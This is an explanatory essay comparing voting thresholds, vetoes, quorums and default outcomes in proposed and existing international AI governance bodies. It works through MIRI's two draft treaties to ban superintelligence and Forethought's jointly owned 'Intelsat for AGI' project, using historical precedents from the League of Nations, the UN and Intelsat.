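# Majority, Supermajority and Unanimity Rules in Proposed International AI Governance Bodies

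## How international bodies take decisions

Every international organisation has a rule, usually in its founding treaty, for how many member states must agree before it can act. Proposed international bodies to govern artificial intelligence (AI) need one too, and the options range from a simple majority to unanimity. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions and listed the choice between consensus and simple majority among the open questions. The choice is also unsettled in older organisations. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory and attribute this to the difficulty of deciding efficiently while protecting members' interests.

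### Fractions, and what they are fractions of

A *simple majority* means more votes in favour than against, or more than half of a stated total. A *supermajority* is any required share greater than half but less than all, most often two-thirds or three-quarters. Under *unanimity*, every member must vote in favour. The *blocking minority* is the smallest group able to stop a decision. It shrinks as the required share rises, and under unanimity it is a single member.

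A treaty that requires a fraction of votes, such as two-thirds, also needs to define the total to which that fraction applies. Many treaties count only members "present and voting". In the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, each member state has one vote. The Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* define members "present and voting" as those who vote yes or no, so members who abstain are not counted in the total.

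Abstentions can decide whether a proposal passes. If a council of 12 votes seven to three in favour, with two members abstaining, the proposal passes under a rule that requires two-thirds of members present and voting, because seven of the ten votes cast is 70%. It fails under a rule that requires two-thirds of all members, because it needs eight votes and has only seven, or 58%. An abstention has the same effect as a no vote under the second rule, whereas the two abstentions lower the number of yes votes needed from eight to seven under the first.

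| Rule | Votes needed | Result at 7 for, 3 against, 2 abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of those voting | 6 of 10 | Passes |
| Majority of all members | 7 of 12 | Passes, with none to spare |
| Two-thirds of those voting | 7 of 10 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of all members | 8 of 12 | Fails |
| Three-quarters of those voting | 8 of 10 | Fails |
| Unanimity | 12 of 12 | Fails |

This problem arose at the United Nations when a member state offered to host the Assembly's thirty-third session in its capital. Some suggested that moving the session required a majority of the whole membership, then 75 votes, and a legal memorandum had to address the question.

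A *quorum* is the number of members who must be present for a decision to be valid. The General Assembly can open a meeting with a third of its members present, but it needs a majority, or 97 of its 193 members, to decide anything. Members who abstain are not counted as voting, so an ordinary resolution could in principle pass by two votes to one with 94 abstentions.

The *default outcome* is what happens if the body decides nothing. Usually the status quo continues. If the Assembly ties, for instance, it votes again within 48 hours, and if it ties again, the proposal fails. But a treaty's drafters can choose a different default, and that choice can matter more than the voting threshold.

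### Unequal votes

All these rules can treat members alike, but vetoes and weighted voting give some members more power than others. A *veto* is the power of one named member to stop a decision alone. Under *weighted voting*, members hold different numbers of votes, for example in proportion to the money they have paid in. Combining weighted votes with a high threshold can give a member a veto that is not written into the treaty. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a research note that its author calls rough and partly drawn from conversations with language models, gives the example of the International Monetary Fund. Amending the Fund's charter takes 85% of the votes, and the United States alone holds enough to block an amendment.

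A *concurrent majority* rule requires separate majorities in two or more groups of members. It is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one whose cooperation the body needs. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, has a council with four chambers, including one each for the largest consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in mining and developing states. According to Forethought, a substantive decision there needs two-thirds of the whole council and at least a tie in every chamber.

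### Consensus

A body decides by *consensus* when it adopts a proposal without a vote because no member formally objects. Unanimity requires a yes from every member, whereas under consensus a government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, perhaps because it does not want to be blamed for wrecking the meeting or expects a favour on another item. Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, cites the rules of the World Trade Organization, under which consensus exists if no member present at the meeting "formally objects to the proposed decision". A member that is absent or merely abstains therefore cannot prevent consensus. In the 12-member council, the two abstainers would not block the proposal, and the three opponents would have to decide whether to object openly.

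Organisations differ in how readily they treat silence as agreement. Under the IMF's by-laws, which do not use the word "consensus", the chair must ascertain the sense of the meeting in place of a formal vote. The UN General Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote, but a state's wish to abstain can be enough to cause one. Lockwood Payton gives the example of a resolution about a report of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspection body. It received 146 votes in favour and none against, with Cuba, Iraq, Jordan, Sudan and Yemen abstaining to put their lack of support on the record.

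It can also be hard to tell when the search for consensus has failed. Delegates to the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea agreed in 1974 not to vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. Before voting on a text, they therefore had to decide, by a two-thirds majority, that those efforts had failed. Lockwood Payton argues that when a formal voting rule applies if consensus fails, states bargain with the likely result of a vote in mind. A member that would lose the vote has little bargaining power if it holds out, and Lockwood Payton expects these same states to press for consensus procedures in the first place.

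### From the League to the United Nations

The earliest international organisations worked by unanimity. Governments held that nobody could impose a decision on a sovereign state, so each member had to be able to refuse. Unanimity also had a practical basis, because no outside authority can make a state carry out a decision it voted against. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) offers this lack of outside enforcement as an explanation of why unanimity remains so widespread.

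Forethought traces the first departures from unanimity to the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, such as the postal and telegraph unions. Unanimity was impractical for their routine work, and their powers were narrow enough for governments to risk losing a vote. It also helped that governments tended to send technical experts, who accepted majority decisions more readily than diplomats did.

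The victors of the First World War returned to unanimity when they founded the League of Nations to keep the peace. Under its Covenant (1919), decisions of the Assembly, where all members sat, and of the smaller Council needed the agreement of every member represented at the meeting. The Covenant made several exceptions. For example, a majority could settle procedure, which included appointing committees to investigate particular matters, and two-thirds of the Assembly could admit a new member.

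The rules were more elaborate for disputes that might lead to war. A majority of the Council could publish a report with recommendations. If every Council member apart from the disputing parties agreed to the report, League members had to refrain from war against any party that complied with it. Without that agreement, each League member reserved the right to take whatever action it considered necessary "for the maintenance of right and justice", including going to war after a three-month delay.

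Leaving the disputing parties out of the count stopped them from blocking a report about themselves, but they could still refuse to take part. In 1925 the Permanent Court of International Justice advised the League Council on a dispute between Turkey and the United Kingdom over the border between Turkey and Iraq. The Court held that the Council had to be unanimous but could fix the border without the two parties' consent, since no one can be judge in his own suit. Valentin Jeutner, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ's interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (2019), objects that this principle exists to keep judges impartial and has no place in a council of political representatives. Jeutner also blames the opinion for Turkey taking no further part in settling the dispute and putting off joining the League for almost ten years.

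The founders of the UN gave up unanimity in the General Assembly. Under Article 18 of the United Nations Charter, "important questions", which include the budget, the admission and expulsion of members, and recommendations on peace and security, need two-thirds of the members present and voting. Everything else takes a simple majority. Powerful states could accept being outvoted there because the Assembly can mostly only recommend.

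The Security Council can bind all UN members, and the great powers insisted on a veto there. The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any nine votes can decide a procedural matter. On all other matters the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a single permanent member can defeat a proposal that the other fourteen support. Seven members without a veto can also defeat a proposal by withholding their votes. (Five were enough before 1965, when an amendment to the UN Charter enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raised the required votes from seven to nine.) A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on sanctions or force.

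A literal reading of "concurring votes" would turn every abstention by a permanent member into a veto. South Africa relied on that reading to challenge the Security Council's request for a legal opinion on South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, since two permanent members had abstained from the vote. The International Court of Justice rejected the objection in *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971) because the Council's members had long accepted that a voluntary abstention does not block a decision. A permanent member can therefore let a resolution pass without endorsing it by abstaining.

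Australia and other states opposed the Security Council veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945. Carlos Romulo, the Philippine delegate, replied that one vote for each state was not democratic either, since it gave a citizen of Iceland the voting power of 1,120 Americans or 3,600 Chinese. Lockwood Payton notes that, by this argument, the populations of India, Indonesia and Brazil gave them a better claim to extra votes than the United Kingdom or France had.

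The IMF and the World Bank made inequality between states explicit by weighting their votes. When governments designed the IMF at Bretton Woods in 1944, Western powers claimed larger voting weights, and weaker states feared that this would expose them to later changes of policy, according to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*. Many organisations have since turned to consensus, a shift that *What Consensus?* (Gould, 2016) found to be widespread and abrupt.

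### The jobs proposed for AI bodies

Maas and Villalobos sort the proposals for AI institutions into seven models, from scientific panels to bodies that would share out the benefits of the technology. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies of existing organisations, ends up less interested in which of them to copy than in which functions AI requires. For voting rules, too, the function is the place to start. Five jobs recur in the debate:

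- assessing the science;
- setting limits on what developers may do;
- ordering inspections;
- approving individual training runs, the computations that produce a new AI model;
- building advanced AI jointly.

A scientific assessment does not change anyone's legal duties. Much of its value depends on how many governments accept it, which is a reason to seek very broad agreement, even if that lets a reluctant government delay or soften a sentence.

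Limits are different because they affect some states more than others. A *compute threshold*, for example, limits the total calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). States with no large AI developers would lose little by voting for a strict threshold, and the few states that have such developers could respond by leaving or never joining. This is a reason to give those few some extra protection, through weighted votes, vetoes or a concurrent majority. But hardware and training methods change, and a limit that needs near-universal agreement to adopt will be just as hard to update.

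The members of a joint project contribute money, staff and computing power, and the largest contributors will expect a larger say. They may still want different rules for different decisions. Forethought reports that ITER, the international fusion reactor project, weights votes by contribution but requires unanimity to set the budget, elect the director-general or admit a new member.

The effect of a voting threshold on training runs depends largely on what happens if the council doesn't act. Suppose the 12-member council needs two-thirds of all its members to act, so that any five can block a decision. If a developer needs the council's approval before starting a run, five members can stop the run. If the developer may go ahead unless the council forbids it, five members can prevent a ban. Raising the threshold therefore makes the first rule stricter and the second more permissive.

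Inspections raise the League's old problem of whether parties to a dispute should vote on it. A *challenge inspection* is a short-notice site inspection that one state requests because it suspects another of a breach. Under unanimity, the suspected state could veto the inspection, and if its vote did not count, an ally still could. Even a delay might defeat the inspection's purpose. The Covenant's rule on committees was a partial answer, since it let a majority order an investigation even where acting on the findings required unanimity.

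## Voting rules in draft AI treaties and in the AI bodies founded so far

Two draft treaties from 2025 specify who would vote in an international AI body, on what, and by what majority. Both would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task. Both come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, that expects such a system to cause human extinction. The drafts share most of their articles and nearly all their technical limits, but their voting rules differ sharply. The earlier draft gives fifteen states one vote each and no veto, while the later one gives votes to only two states, each of which can block the other.

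### Fifteen members and no veto

The earlier text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance. An International Superintelligence Agency would enforce these limits. The agency would have a conference of all member states, an Executive Council of fifteen, and a technical secretariat under a Director-General. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

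Five of the Council's fifteen seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The other ten go to states elected for two-year terms, with an equitable spread across regions. The permanent members have no veto here, so the United States and China, which lead the world in AI, have two of the fifteen votes between them. The ten elected members make up exactly two-thirds of the Council, which is also its quorum. They could hold a valid meeting without any permanent members and, if they all agreed, take any decision open to the Council.

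A challenge inspection requires a majority vote. Appointing or dismissing the Director-General requires two-thirds, as does exempting a type of training from the limits, such as training for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The Director-General must also consider the exempted activity safe. The exemption rule seems to conflict with the article on the Council, which requires two-thirds to appoint or dismiss the Director-General and a majority for "all other decisions". Lawyers would normally apply the more specific rule.

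For most of these decisions, the draft does not specify whether the fraction applies to all fifteen members or only to those at the meeting. The difference is large when attendance is low. In the table below, the first number is the yes votes needed, and the number in brackets is how many members present can block the decision by not voting yes. The middle column assumes that nobody abstains.

| Decision | All 15 attend | 10 attend, share of those present | 10 attend, share of all 15 |
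|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection (majority) | 8 (8) | 6 (5) | 8 (3) |
| Director-General or exemption (two-thirds) | 10 (6) | 7 (4) | 10 (1) |

If ten members attend a meeting, the Council could appoint a Director-General with seven votes on one reading but would need all ten on the other.

One clause does define the base for calculating a majority. When the Council considers a change proposed by the secretariat, it seeks consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a majority of members "present and voting". If ten members are present and five abstain, three votes to two would be enough. The clause begins by referring to "matters of substance" in general, so a state could argue that it also covers inspections.

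Members can also block a decision by denying the Council a quorum. If six members stay away, only nine are left, and the Council cannot decide anything. Six members willing to boycott a meeting openly can therefore stop a decision that formally needs eight votes to defeat. The five permanent members could do this if one elected member joined them.

*If Anyone Builds It* sets no special threshold for finding that a state has broken the treaty, so the default simple-majority rule applies. After such a finding, the Council can require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes on data centres. Recommending a strike therefore takes fewer votes than appointing the Director-General. A member state may also carry out a strike without the Council's permission, on credible evidence and as a last resort, and the Council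 reviews the action afterwards.

The draft leaves a larger gap in its rules for the conference of all member states, which adopts the budget, elects the Council's ten rotating members and revises the treaty's annexes. Each state has one vote, and more than half must attend, but the draft does not say how many votes a decision needs.

Amending the treaty is much harder than anything the Council does. There are two routes, and a single party can block an amendment on either. On the standard route, any state can propose an amendment, a third of the parties must support considering it, and all parties must then accept it "with no negative votes". That wording leaves it unclear whether an abstention counts as acceptance. Amendments that the Council recommends follow a faster route and pass unless a party rejects them within 90 days, so a party that doesn't respond in time counts as agreeing.

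Changes to the treaty's purposes or voting procedures count as amendments, but changes to definitions and technical limits do not. Eight states could therefore approve a tenfold cut in the compute threshold once the secretariat had proposed it, while a single state could block any change to the voting rule that allowed this. The draft does not provide a way to settle disputes over whether a change is technical, although the answer determines which voting rule applies.

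### Two members, each with a veto

Two months later MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the fifteen-member Council with one that initially consists of the United States and China. The two must reach consensus on all "proactive" decisions, and if they cannot, nothing changes. Each can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which replaces the earlier draft's secretariat.

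This draft removes the conference of all member states. States outside the Council can join its debates if it invites them, and can suggest amendments, which the Council is free to ignore. Only Council members pay for the regular budget, whereas the September draft divides the cost among all parties.

Scher and colleagues keep the Council small mainly because they think no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They also expect other powerful states to join only if membership serves their security and economic interests, and they leave the choice of which of these states get a Council seat to negotiations.

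Another reason is speed. The paper argues that the agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve a change, and the technical body can act quickly as long as neither Council member objects. The design is also meant to leave the two governments as much autonomy as possible. Each would run its own verification effort with its own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both.

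The argument that two governments can settle a text faster than fifteen is convincing for matters on which Washington and Beijing agree. But a council of two under consensus cannot decide anything on which they disagree, while a council of fifteen under majority rule can outvote a dissenter. This affects recurring decisions as well as emergencies. The Director-General serves a four-year term, and the draft does not provide for an acting head if the two governments cannot agree on a successor. It also makes no provision for a year in which they fail to agree on a budget.

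Enlarging the Council would make this worse, because every new member would have a veto. If all five permanent members of the Security Council joined, any one of them could block a decision, and the case for a small Council would be a reason not to admit them. Changing the governance structure requires an amendment, which both existing members must approve, so either could also keep a third state out.

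The draft does not define consensus, so it leaves open whether silence counts as agreement. MIRI's *Summary* uses the phrase "unanimous consensus", which suggests that both governments must actively agree. If one of the two member governments avoids answering, perhaps because its ministries are divided, the other's proposal passes only if silence counts as agreement.

The revision reduces the influence of every state except the Council's two members. Under the September draft, each party could block an amendment. Under the November draft, the two Council members can amend the agreement by themselves and need only circulate and explain the proposal. The commentary by Scher and colleagues describes major revisions as requiring "substantial support from the parties", but the article itself requires no support beyond the Council's consensus.

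A state that disliked an amendment could withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its large clusters of AI chips, and after leaving it would still be exposed to Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. The exploitation cost (the harm a member expects from decisions passed against its will) is therefore high for every member outside the Council, and the option to withdraw does little to reduce it. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway, because they come to see the danger, want access to AI infrastructure and security, or are pressured by the two powers.

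Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its diplomatic position rules out ordinary membership. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under this plan, Taiwan would have no vote on the agreement's chip controls.

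### What happens when the Council cannot agree

The two drafts cover nearly the same decisions, so their voting rules can be compared one decision at a time. The last column gives the default outcome, which determines whom a veto helps.

| Decision | September draft | November draft | If agreement fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an emergency cut in the compute threshold | Majority of those voting | Both countries | The old, higher threshold returns |
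| Start a reported training run | No reply from the agency within 30 days is enough, unless it asks for more time | Written approval from inspectors of both countries | September: the run can start. November: it cannot |
| Exempt a type of training | Two-thirds, and the Director-General considers it safe | The technical body, if neither country vetoes | The limits still apply |
| Carry out a challenge inspection | Majority | Both countries | No inspection |
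| Amend the treaty | All parties | Both countries | The text stays as it is |

As an example of the first row, suppose researchers find a much more efficient training method, and the Director-General concludes that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could now produce a dangerous system. Both drafts let the Director-General change the threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk. The Director-General lowers it to 10²³ FLOP, and the new limit applies for thirty days, after which it needs the Council's approval to stay in force.

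Under the September draft, the Council spends up to 24 hours looking for consensus and then votes. If all fifteen members vote, a majority of eight decides whether to keep the lower limit. Six members can also end it by staying away until the thirty days run out. Under the November draft, the United States or China can end it alone by withholding approval, which returns the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP on day thirty-one.

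In this case the veto favours the looser rule, even though the agreement is meant to restrict AI. A government with a large domestic AI developer would lose most from a lower limit, and it can restore the higher one. It may not have to wait for the deadline, since each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The draft leaves unclear whether that power applies during the first thirty days. Neither draft addresses whether the Director-General could issue the same emergency change again on day thirty-one.

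Scher and colleagues write that the agreement can withstand short-term pressure to weaken it because both governments must consent to relaxing a threshold. This protects against deliberate relaxation, but both must also consent to tightening a threshold, and the paper explains that a fixed threshold tends to loosen over time. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. At that pace, after two years, a training run just under an unchanged limit would reach a capability that initially required nine times as much computation.

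Both drafts also restrict research into better training methods, to slow the progress that makes a fixed threshold outdated. Deadlock over changing the threshold would do little harm if these restrictions worked perfectly, but Scher and colleagues expect some progress to get past them, and plan regular tests of new models partly to find out how much. The September rule is better suited to a threshold that may need lowering every year or two. A government afraid of being outvoted on its own industry would prefer the November rule.

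### Approving a training run

The November veto has the opposite effect on individual training runs. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Either can refuse or demand changes, and they must also check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. If the two governments are on bad terms and their inspectors stop cooperating, no reported run can begin anywhere in the coalition.

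Under the September draft, by contrast, a planned run is approved if the agency does not reply within thirty days of a state reporting it. The report includes the run's code and an estimate of the computation. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice, but a state can appeal to the Director-General or the Council if the delay becomes excessive. Runs would therefore go ahead if the agency were too overworked or paralysed to respond, but a cautious agency could hold them up for a long time.

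The rule covers fairly small projects. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI chip of a few years ago, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. A university in Brazil or France could need the signatures of an American and a Chinese official for a week's work, and its own government would have no say. This burden is much heavier than those the Council's other powers impose on ordinary states, which would probably try to renegotiate it early on.

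In both drafts, the technical body can order a pause in a run that has already started if monitoring finds worrying capabilities. In the November draft, a Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, which, read literally, include pause orders. The United States could thus refuse permission for an American company's run, or grant it and later veto an order to pause it. The drafters may not have intended the veto to cover pauses. A clause excluding pause orders from the veto, or letting either inspector withdraw approval, would prevent this.

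Exemptions allow training that the treaty otherwise bans or restricts, so a member that blocks one keeps the stricter rule in place. The September draft requires a two-thirds vote for exemptions, which makes it somewhat harder to loosen the limits than to tighten them, at least when all fifteen members attend. Six members can then refuse an exemption, while it takes eight to defeat a proposal to lower the threshold.

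### Inspecting a member of the Council

Both drafts allow challenge inspections of suspected sites. A state can request one, or the Council can take up a suspicion raised by the agency's analysts. After the Council approves, the state concerned has 24 hours to grant access. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

Neither draft excludes a suspected state from the vote, although the League of Nations had such a rule for disputes. The state's ability to block an inspection therefore depends on the voting threshold. Under the September draft, a suspected Council member has one of fifteen votes and no veto. If every member attends and votes, it needs seven others on its side to prevent the inspection. A great power with many allies may be able to get them.

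Under the November draft, a challenge inspection requires "consensus of the Executive Council", so either China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory or in a third country it wished to protect. Challenge inspections would therefore work best against states outside the Council that neither power wished to protect, and worst against the two states with the most advanced AI. Scher and colleagues call the inspections a critical function, because without a credible threat of detection each side may fear that the other is cheating. They modelled the mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the convention's own council votes to stop it.

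Their draft offers substitutes that don't need a vote. The two governments would have inspectors at declared data centres at all times, and would use satellites, intercepted communications and whistleblowers to look for undeclared ones. These methods could well produce strong evidence of a hidden facility, but inspectors would still need the suspected government's consent to enter it.

Without that consent, the accuser could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force, again without a vote. The accused could not veto a Protective Action, but it could veto a formal finding that it had violated the agreement. Likewise, a state that had used force could veto a finding that the force was disproportionate. The veto would thus keep the Council from ruling on the most dangerous disputes between its two members.

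The September and November drafts share a weakness. Both require the inspection team to consist of people approved by both the requesting state and the state under inspection, so a government that lost the vote could try to reopen the dispute by objecting to inspectors. Both drafts have the technical staff keep lists of approved inspectors. The problem would be small if governments had to approve these lists in advance and could not remove names during a crisis, but neither draft includes that condition.

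Both drafts also limit inspections to twenty a year in any one state's territory. A majority of the Council can raise the limit under the September draft, but the November draft requires consensus, so the United States and China can each block an increase for their own territory.

### Other treaty proposals

Some proposals have no voting rule because they leave the decision-making body for later. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty whose main provision was a worldwide cap on training compute, an idea that both MIRI drafts develop further. Miotti and Wasil left the agency that would enforce the cap to future negotiations.

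Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a compute threshold and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Allowing any institute to order a pause alone would in effect let the most cautious one set policy for all, while requiring unanimity would let the most permissive one block any pause.

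### The bodies that exist

Governments have founded two AI bodies whose voting procedures are relevant here, apart from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence and does not make rules. The newer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and will host in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of them to approve the agreement.

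The agreement contains decision-making procedures. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists them among the agreement's contents, along with the organisation's purposes, functions, structure and membership. Neither that article nor the ministry's announcement describes the procedures. The Chinese legislature's decision of 6 November to ratify the agreement, published in full in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence and does not describe them either.

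The stated principles are only weak evidence of the voting rules. Xinhua lists sovereign equality, mutual respect and consultation, which would fit one vote per state, consensus, or both. These principles would not rule out privileges for some members, since the UN Charter also proclaims the sovereign equality of all members but gives five of them a veto.

The voting rule will probably matter less in this organisation than it would under either MIRI draft, because the organisation plans to help developing countries build up their AI capacity, bring suppliers and users of the technology together for practical projects, and support the UN's role in AI governance. Xinhua describes it as a platform for cooperation that will not place unnecessary restrictions on any country's AI development. An outvoted member might lose a training programme or a budget dispute, but it would not have to shut down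 a data centre. The rule would become more important if the members later gave the organisation power to set binding standards, and by then it might be hard to change.

The other body is the Conference of the Parties to the framework convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Under the convention, which opened for signature in 2024, governments use the Conference to discuss how to apply the convention and can make recommendations. The convention leaves most of the voting rules to the Conference, which must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. Any party can therefore object to a procedure that would let the others outvote it later. A government that expects to be in the minority has most influence at this stage, before any substantive votes.

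Founding texts and drafts are much better evidence of what their writers wanted a voting rule to do than of how it would work in practice. Scher and colleagues point out that governments have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments have instead adapted it through review conferences, held every five years, where they work by consensus. Security Council members came to accept that a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution, although the Charter's wording suggests that it does. No government has negotiated or voted under either MIRI draft, and nobody can tell from the text whether six members would boycott a meeting of the proposed Council or whether China and the United States would use their vetoes sparingly.

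## Who could pass or block decisions in a jointly owned AI project

Both MIRI drafts would halt the development of superintelligence. Alternatively, several governments could build it together and share control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines such a project, called "Intelsat for AGI" after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than human experts. The note includes a short draft treaty, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

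The nine founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to the chip supply chain (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). Members would fund the project and share its profits, and they would need its approval for any training run of their own above 10²⁷ FLOP. Each member's votes would depend on its ownership share of the project.

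### What each share of the equity could do

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go free of charge to countries in good standing, which are those that have neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. Later buyers could acquire the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy shares, but only countries could vote.

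Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States, with 52%, could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds, so the United States could block any of them but would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass one.

If all nine founders agree, they have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need. The outsiders together have 33%, just short of a blocking minority. But any one defection would probably leave the founders without enough votes. If the eight founders other than the United States divided their 15% equally, each would have about 1.9%, and without one of them the founders would have 65.1%. If other governments bought the whole 23%, the United States could pass a major decision with their votes and no support from its fellow founders.

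These figures assume that every share carries a vote. However, companies might buy some or all of the 23%, and their shares might not carry votes. It is also unclear whether the countries in good standing would vote, because they receive their equity without investing, and Forethought's proposal gives seats on the board of governors only to countries that provide more than 1% of the investment. The table shows how the result changes if the two-thirds rule counts only voting shares and every voter takes part.

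| Who holds the 23% | Do states in good standing vote? | Voting shares | US share of votes | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Governments | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States passes the two-thirds test alone in the two cases where companies hold the 23%, and also while the 23% remains unsold. It would therefore have the most control at the start, when the project chooses which company will develop the AI. It can no longer pass the test alone once other governments have bought more than one percentage point of the equity if states in good standing vote, or more than eleven points if those states do not vote.

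The drafters could instead require two-thirds of all equity, including shares that carry no vote. Company shares would then have the same effect as abstentions in a council that counts all its members, making every major decision harder to pass. With 77 voting shares and 66.7 needed to pass a decision, any shareholder or group holding more than 10.3 voting shares could block it. Six of the eight smaller founders could do this together if their holdings were equal. Whether selling shares to companies strengthens the United States or its partners therefore depends on whether the two-thirds is calculated from voting shares or all equity.

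### The founders' condition

The plan's summary also requires at least two-thirds of the founders, each counted once, to agree to major decisions. Six of the nine would have to say yes, so any four could block a decision. This is a concurrent majority, with one test based on money and the other on the number of states.

The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition. Forethought does not explain the omission, which may be an oversight. The condition would mean that the United States always needed the support of five other founders to make a major decision. Without it, the United States could make every major decision alone whenever it held two-thirds of the votes. The treaty's list of major decisions includes deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone could copy once released), and amending the treaty.

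Five partners might not be enough, however. If all 100 shares carry votes and the eight hold equal amounts, the United States and five partners would have 61.4% of the votes. They would meet the founders' condition but still need another 5.3 percentage points.

The founders' condition also does not cover ordinary decisions, some of which are important. The draft treaty lets the project change the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold and approve members' own training runs, and neither power is on the list of major decisions. Read literally, the treaty would allow the United States to approve a run by an American company and refuse one by a Japanese company. Enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision, so Japan could argue that its case belongs in that category. The draft provides no way to settle that argument. If a simple majority settled it, the United States could decide which rule applied to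 its own proposals.

### How Intelsat shared control with a dominant member

The United States also held a majority of the votes when Intelsat began in 1964. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave it 61 of 100 votes. The United Kingdom had 8.4, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each. The governing committee had to seek unanimity, but if that failed, it could decide most matters by a majority of votes cast.

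Fourteen matters had a higher threshold, including budgets, large contracts, satellite launches and the type of satellite system. The members in favour needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. The United States, as the largest member, could therefore block these decisions but needed at least 12.5 votes from others to pass them. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, and all the other original members were European, so the United States needed some European support.

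The Europeans could use this to delay a decision but not to block it permanently. If the committee had not settled certain questions about satellites, budgets, contracts or launches within sixty days, the required margin fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5, and the United States could proceed with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan. But existing members' votes shrank in proportion as new members joined. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes in total, which would leave the United States with about 50.6 and Canada, Australia and Japan with about 7.1 combined, less than the 8.5 needed.

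The committee's quorum rule was another safeguard. The members present together needed at least 8.5 more votes than the largest member had, so the United States could not hold a valid meeting alone, even for decisions it had enough votes to pass. Intelsat for AGI has no such rule.

Intelsat measured its margin from the largest member's votes, so the United States needed partners however large its share became, which a fixed two-thirds threshold would not have ensured. The same formula in the AI project would remove the problem of company shares, since the United States would need another 12.5% of the votes even if it already held 67.5%.

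The United States accepted these limits although it had the technology and money to build a satellite system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and that imposing a system on other countries would have undermined that victory. It also needed ground stations abroad. In return for favourable interim terms, it promised to negotiate permanent ones later, and everyone expected its technological lead to have shrunk by then.

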